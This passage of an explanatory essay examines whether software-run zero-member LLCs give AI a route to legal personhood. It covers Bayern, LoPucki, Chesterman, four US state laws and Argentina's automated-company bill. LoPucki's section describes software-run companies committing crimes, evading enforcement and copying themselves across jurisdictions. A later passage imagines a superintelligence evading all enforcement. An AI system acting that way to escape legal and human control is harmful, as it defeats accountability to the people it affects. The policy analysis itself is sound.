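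Bryson's point about deterrence is harder to answer with money. Insurance would pay the victim, but nobody at the drone company would fear prosecution or disgrace. Her claim that no penalty can matter to an AI system is too strong, since a designer can program it to treat damages as a cost and avoid them. But the company can lose only the $50,000 it has, so a program that weighed the risk purely in money would count a $400,000 injury as a $50,000 cost. The owners of a small human-run company have a similar incentive to take risks, but they can also go to prison for their own crimes.

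### Advice that leaves the door open

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant advise lawmakers not to extend legal personhood to AI, but Bayern says his route does not require lawmakers to extend anything. A state legislature could follow their advice by leaving its LLC statute unchanged, and a founder could still form a zero-member LLC there if Bayern reads the statute correctly. Scherer's objection to memberless companies, if courts accepted it, would do more to stop that founder than anything in the 2017 article.

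In the last sentence of their article, Bryson, Diamantis and Grant say they want to ensure that purely synthetic entities never become persons "either in law or fact". If Bayern is right, inaction would not achieve this. Legislatures would have to close his route, for example by requiring every LLC to have a human with power to overrule its software. Bryson's blog post suggests a milder reform. A legislature could make founders liable for what their companies do after they leave, which would give the drone company's victim someone to sue without banning the company.

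### LoPucki's warning

In *Algorithmic Entities*, Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at UCLA, responds directly to Bayern. He doubts that a company can stay without members but accepts that two LLCs can own each other, and he thinks software could control most other kinds of company too. To test corporate law, he formed a Delaware corporation with an LLC as its manager instead of a board of directors. The state issued the charter, but that does not show that a court would uphold the arrangement.

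LoPucki expects companies controlled by software to do best in crime, because they are hard to catch and impossible to imprison. Software can already demand ransoms in Bitcoin, but it needs an identity to rent an office, open a bank account or sue. A company provides one legally, whereas a fake human identity is a fraud that someone may discover. He also argues that removing the last human makes a company more dangerous, because even an unscrupulous person would usually refuse to do some things, and police can threaten that person with jail.

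Software is also easy to copy. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions, each with a 90 percent chance of passing a ban. A company that copied itself into all ten would, on average, survive in one. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance that at least one jurisdiction did not pass a ban would be about 65 percent.

LoPucki's most practical argument is that states compete for company registrations. Founders can choose where to register, so a state that tightens its rules may lose fees to another. Delaware took more than a quarter of its revenue from registrations in the mid-2000s. Many places also do little to check who is forming a company. LoPucki cites an experiment by the political scientist J. C. Sharman, who emailed 54 firms that set up companies for clients. Of the 45 that gave valid replies, 17 were willing to form one without independent proof of his identity.

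LoPucki thought the United States was unlikely to make companies identify their real owners, and cited an estimate that gave an earlier bill a 1 percent chance. Congress passed such a law in January 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury Department exempted companies formed in the United States. He was wrong about Congress, but the exemption fits his view that disclosure rules are hard to sustain. His wider prediction, that human survival may depend on reforming company law, is much more speculative. It assumes that software can run a profitable criminal business by itself and that it would need to control a company to do so.

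### Bayern's defense of such companies

Bayern had already given a brief policy defense in his 2016 article, where he preferred allowing some experiments to waiting for legislation. He saw few systematic drawbacks, because software can do nearly everything he describes with the help of one willing person or company. The drone software, for example, could make the same decisions for a human owner who always agreed. LoPucki replies that the owner could change their mind, and that the police could arrest them. Bayern's comparison works well for routine business, where the owner would never have stepped in, but badly for serious crime, where a human might have refused.

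Bayern's 2021 book has a chapter on the question, "The Advantages of Autonomous Organizations". He says in the preface that he is not a techno-utopian and that the social effects of technology are hard to predict. He considers it an advantage that his approach avoids the question of which machines deserve rights. He is skeptical of vague appeals to human dignity, and doubts that working for an AI would be less dignified than working for a modern corporation. The book's index lists LoPucki on several pages but has no entry for Bryson, Diamantis or Grant.

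Founders could also have good reasons to want such a company. Bayern and colleagues describe a donor who wants to preserve a digital archive forever and trusts software more than future managers. Even LoPucki accepts that a charity run by software might follow its donors' instructions more faithfully than existing charities do.

When an interviewer asked in 2021 whether legal personhood would give software too much control, Bayern answered that he meant only thin personhood. This is a good reply to someone who fears that software will gain political rights, but it does not answer LoPucki, since a criminal enterprise would need only thin personhood. It also does not help the drone company's victim.

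Bayern also seems to have changed his mind about how easily lawmakers could stop such companies. In 2016 he wrote that legislatures could easily amend their LLC statutes if they disliked the idea. In the interview he said these structures would be very hard to prevent because there are so many jurisdictions and ways to set them up. Both statements can be true, since one state can change its statute without affecting the other forty-nine. But in the second, Bayern concedes much of LoPucki's point about competition between states.

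A state could still regulate what such companies do within its borders. For example, it could require every company that flies drones over its streets to carry $400,000 of insurance, wherever the company was formed.

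## Where do Chesterman and recent lawmakers draw the limit?

Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, thinks most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons but should not do so yet. Since 2022, four US states have passed laws that deny AI personhood, while Argentina's government has proposed a law for companies run by AI. The US laws do not mention companies without members, and Chesterman discusses Bayern in only two sentences.

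### Blame, reward and resemblance

Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, has little doubt that a state could make an AI system a legal person, since states have already done this for Indian temples and a New Zealand river. The harder issue is whether a state should, and he divides the possible reasons into instrumental and inherent ones.

Instrumental reasons for giving an AI system legal personality are about how it would benefit everyone else. There might be someone to blame when the system causes harm, or someone to reward when it makes something valuable. An inherent reason is that the system deserves the status because of what it is, as humans are legal persons because they are human. Chesterman thinks advocates often mix the two. They compare AI with companies, which look nothing like people, but their examples tend to be humanoid robots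 rather than household appliances.

Chesterman thinks accountability gaps are often overstated. He points out, as the Commission's expert group did, that a robot without property could not pay damages. Like Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, he expects legal personality to shift responsibility away from existing legal persons.

Contracts don't require a new legal person either. Trading programs already make agreements with each other on behalf of firms, and courts can handle the mistakes. Chesterman cites *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), in which programs traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew and upheld the trades.

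Chesterman thinks punishing AI systems would add little, because a state can recall a dangerous product or revoke a license without convicting anything of a crime. A fine would deter an AI system only if it were programmed to maximize money without taking the criminal law itself into account. Like Bryson, he thinks fines on companies work because they influence the humans in charge.

The argument from reward is about copyright and patents. Copyright is supposed to encourage people to create, but software doesn't need royalties to produce work. Where someone's investment deserves protection, the law can give the rights to a person or company. Since 1988, British law has treated whoever made the arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author. In December 2019, a Chinese court held that a rival could not copy a financial report written by Tencent's program Dreamwriter, and awarded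 Tencent 1,500 yuan.

Patents are a harder case. In 2019 Stephen Thaler filed applications that named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. The British patent office accepted that DABUS had made the inventions but rejected the applications because an inventor must be human. Under the law Chesterman describes, if no human contributes significantly to an invention, nobody can patent it. A legislature could fill this gap by giving the patent to the system's owner.

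Chesterman looks to animals when considering whether AI's inherent qualities could justify legal personality. In 2013 campaigners asked New York courts to free four chimpanzees. An appeals court refused, reasoning that chimpanzees cannot have legal duties and so cannot have a right to liberty. Chesterman finds this curious, since infants have no duties either. But if courts will not recognize chimpanzees as legal persons, he sees little hope for AI claims based on inherent qualities.

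### Too simple and too complex

Chesterman concludes that most arguments for AI personality are both too simple and too complex. They are too simple because AI systems differ by degree, so there is no clear category for a legislature to recognize. A self-driving car and a program that sorts job applications have little in common, and a system spread over many computers may have no obvious boundary. If a particular system did need legal personality, existing legal forms could supply it, for example by giving each car its own company.

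Chesterman finds the arguments for AI legal personality too complex because they depend on unstated assumptions about future machines that would deserve it. Many rest on what Neil Richards and William Smart call the "android fallacy", treating a machine as human because it looks or talks like a person. For the foreseeable future, Chesterman would hold users, owners and manufacturers responsible.

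The first criticism hardly affects Bayern because his technique needs no definition of AI. Chesterman comes close to the entity route when he suggests that existing legal forms could meet a real need. But he warns that the likely beneficiaries would be producers and users, who would escape some or all of their liability.

### A "somewhat tortured interpretation"

Chesterman mentions Bayern in a passage about company boards. In 2014 a Hong Kong venture capital firm announced it had appointed a program called Vital to its board. The appointment had no effect under Hong Kong law, and the firm's managing partner later admitted that the firm treated Vital only as an observer. Most jurisdictions require human directors, although some let one company serve on the board of another. Directors who delegate work to software remain responsible for managing the company.

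Chesterman says that Bayern has "gone further" by arguing that loopholes in US law allow LLCs with no human members. He calls this "a somewhat tortured interpretation", but thinks it suggests how legal personality might adapt.

Chesterman mistakenly says that the founder creates a company, adds an AI system as a member and then resigns. In Bayern's technique, the founder never makes the software a member, which would be impossible if software is not a legal person. The interpretation therefore seems tortured partly because of a step that Bayern does not take. A permanently memberless company is still an odd use of an LLC statute, but Chesterman does not examine the statutes. Scherer's objection is more useful because it identifies the words that might defeat the technique.

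### The 2026 essay on superintelligence

Chesterman reused some of this material in his 2021 book *We, the Robots?* and returned to it in January 2026 in *From Slaves to Synths*. He keeps his main conclusion that most legal systems could give AI personality, but none has to and all should refrain for now.

Chesterman now puts more weight on the contrast between AI systems and companies. A company is made up of people, so its decisions can ultimately be traced to them, but even the makers of an AI system may be unable to explain what it does. He would require traceable code, strict duties of oversight and financial security for possible harm, rather than make AI systems legal persons.

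Chesterman accepts that states could create corporate structures for AI systems, provided that any limit on liability is transparent and follows the rules for other companies. A zero-member LLC would meet only part of this condition. Customers can tell from the letters "LLC" that liability is limited, but not that the company has no members. Such a company also falls between the two sides of his contrast, because it is legally a company but has no people inside it to whom anyone could trace a decision.

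Two developments might change Chesterman's conclusion. One is an AI system so independent that existing law could not hold any human or company responsible for it. A legislature could then create a new kind of legal person for instrumental reasons. The other is a machine that showed sustained consciousness, self-awareness and moral responsibility. Denying it recognition might repeat the exclusion of slaves and women from full legal personality. He sees no evidence of such a machine so far.

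Licenses, liability and penalties work only if the state can enforce them. A superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in almost every field, might predict and evade every attempt at enforcement, and calling it a legal person would not make it obey. In 2020 Chesterman suggested, as a thought experiment, that bringing AI systems into the legal system early might help teach a later superintelligence to share human values. The 2026 essay still treats law as a possible means of coexistence but leaves open whether human law would survive at all.

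The essay lists four policies that states could adopt:

- reserve legal personality for humans and "their collective institutions"
- make it a crime to build self-aware or self-replicating machines
- let AI systems act for humans in limited fields, such as trading and logistics, but never in their own name
- agree an international charter, so that no country destabilizes the law elsewhere by granting or denying recognition alone.

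US states have come closest to the first policy, but they worded it differently. The policy's own wording might exclude a zero-member LLC, because a company with no people in it is hard to describe as a collective institution of humans.

### The state laws against AI personhood

Idaho passed the first such law in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and AI was not its main target. Liebman (2026) recounts in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that Representative Tammy Nichols warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that owned themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Her bill passed the House 50 to 17 and the Senate 30 to 5 (Idaho Legislature, *House Bill 720*, 2022).

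Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) provides that "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". It also preserves the status of any "corporation, or other legal or business entity" that Idaho law recognized before July 1, 2022.

Utah's law is more detailed. Under Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024), a governmental entity, which includes the courts and the legislature, "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI, land, weather, plants and other things. "Legal personhood" covers the rights and obligations of an individual and also those of "a person other than an individual", such as a company. Utah therefore denies AI even the limited personhood that Bayern has in mind.

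North Dakota and Tennessee instead changed how their state codes define "person". The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361*, from 2023, excludes AI from the definition. Liebman notes that an earlier version would also have denied personhood to corporations. Tennessee's law dates from April 2026. According to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy (2025), the state's definition no longer includes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware or any type of machine.

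| State | Year | Effect on AI | Treatment of companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | Nobody may grant it personhood | Preserves entities recognized before July 1, 2022 |
| North Dakota | 2023 | Not a "person" in the state code | "Person" includes companies |
| Utah | 2024 | Public bodies may not grant or recognize its personhood | Not on the list of excluded things |
| Tennessee | 2026 | Not a "person" in the state code | "Person" included companies in the bill as introduced |

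AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) describes all four laws as bans and counts similar bills in twelve states since 2022. Liebman is more precise about North Dakota's law, which only supplies a definition for interpreting other statutes. Tennessee's appears to work the same way. Neither a definition nor a ban stops a legislature from giving AI some rights later, since it can repeal its own laws.

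Other proposals go further. Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare AI systems non-sentient, forbid them to marry or own property, and make owners or users responsible for any harm. *The Personhood Predicament*, by the lawyers Forrest and Caravello, described the bill in June 2026 as stalled in committee. James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that Kentucky Representative Adrielle Camuel plans a bill under which AI could not be considered a person or used as a shield from criminal liability.

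### Do these laws reach a zero-member LLC?

No court appears to have applied any of the four laws to a company run by software, so the two readings below are inferences from the laws' wording.

On the narrow reading, the laws do not affect Bayern's technique, because they deny personhood to AI and the legal person in his technique is the LLC. If a zero-member LLC rents disk space in Utah, the company is the tenant, and a court can enforce the lease without recognizing the software as having any rights. North Dakota's code, as published by Counsel Stack, supports this reading because its definition of "person" includes an "organization", which includes an LLC. A rule that software is not a person would stop a founder from making it a member, as in Chesterman's version of the technique, but in Bayern's version the software does not have to be a member.

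On the broad reading, a court would look at who or what benefits from the company's status. If software makes every decision and no human has a stake in the company, enforcing the company's rights might amount to recognizing the legal personhood of AI. Utah's law supports this reading best, because it covers the rights of non-human legal persons and applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law". A judge who thought the legislature wanted to keep AI from holding property might refuse to let a founder get around that with an operating agreement.

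The narrow reading fits the words better. The second sentence of Idaho's law shows that the legislature wanted to protect companies. The cutoff date in that sentence could refer either to types of entity or to individual companies that already existed. But an LLC formed in 2026 should not need that protection, because LLCs are not among the things Idaho denies personhood.

The broad reading would also undermine Utah's law, which is meant to keep people accountable. In Utah, "legal personhood" includes obligations, so under this reading a court could not recognize the LLC's obligations. If the LLC lost a customer's files, the customer would have nobody to sue except perhaps the founder, who may have done nothing wrong.

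Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, suggests in her conversation with Caravello that AI might obtain legal personhood "by a derivation" through a company whose only asset is an AI model. AI Frontiers notes that the state laws do not address whether non-persons may run corporations. Linda Halsey, whose 2024 article Liebman cites, thinks Idaho's ban conflicts with the legal personhood of corporations operated through AI and should be repealed. If the ban is read narrowly, there is no conflict, but it achieves much less than its supporters may have expected.

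The four laws also don't change the rules on LLC membership. Idaho, Utah and North Dakota base their LLC statutes on the uniform act that Bayern relies on. A founder there would face the same uncertainty about the 90-day rule as in any other state that adopted it.

Ohio's bill comes closer to blocking Bayern's route because it would bar AI from serving as an officer, director or manager of a company. Caravello thinks a company whose only asset was AI would then still need a human in one of those jobs. A court could well decide that software which makes every decision is a manager, whatever the operating agreement calls it, though a founder might argue that the software holds no office and the company merely follows its output.

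Some states have made it easier for code to manage companies. Wyoming's 2021 law on decentralized autonomous organizations let founders assign management to a smart contract, which is self-executing code on a blockchain. An amendment the next year gave members at least a shared role in management. Tennessee passed a similar law in 2022 that lets a company choose management by smart contract. Tennessee has denied that software is a person but allows it to manage a company, which is a legal person. This further supports the narrow reading. But Wyoming's law also requires at least one member, so it does not authorize Bayern's fourth step.

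### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government wants to openly authorize companies run by AI. Its bill would replace the company law in force since 1972 and add automated companies and decentralized autonomous organizations, according to Muñoz (2026), in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*. The government presented the plan as a world first. Perfil's *El Senado debate la nueva ley que permitirá crear empresas sin humanos* (2026) describes it as part of a wider reform that would also move more company business online and reduce the state's role in how companies organize themselves.

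According to Forrest and Caravello's summary, President Javier Milei argued in the *Financial Times* in June 2026 that limited liability had made major economic innovation possible and that "non-human" corporations now need it too. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied in the same newspaper that legal status for such companies could give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. He also warned that a country recognizing them might become an "AI state", where non-human corporations would govern the inhabitants.

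The draft was more cautious than Milei's argument suggested. It would have required even an automated company to have a human representative and a promoter with unlimited liability. The victim of the $400,000 drone accident could then recover from a solvent promoter what the company could not pay. This would meet much of Bryson, Diamantis and Grant's objection, but it would also remove much of the limited liability that Milei considers essential.

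Federico Sturzenegger, the minister of deregulation, defended the bill before the Senate's General Legislation Committee in late June. Muñoz reports objections about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. According to Ybarra's *Senado* (2026), the bill then stalled until August, when the government revived the committee debate despite the criticism. That month, the government announced that a responsible human or legal person would be required. La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026) reports that specialists who spoke to the committee disagreed about the plan. The bill was still in committee in mid-August, and there is no sign that it had become law by early December 2026.

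If Bayern is right, Argentina's claim to a world first is doubtful, because founders in the United States have for years been able to create companies run by software without a human representative. The plan also has a legislative predecessor in Wyoming's 2021 law. Argentina could still be the first country to regulate automated companies in its general company law. Founders there would not have to rely on a disputed reading of rules about missing members, and people harmed by a company would know whom to pursue.

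How well that protection works depends on the August change. If the responsible party can be a legal person, a founder might choose another company with little money, or even a zero-member LLC formed in the United States. To prevent this, the law would have to require a human somewhere in the chain of responsibility, or enough insurance to pay the company's victims.
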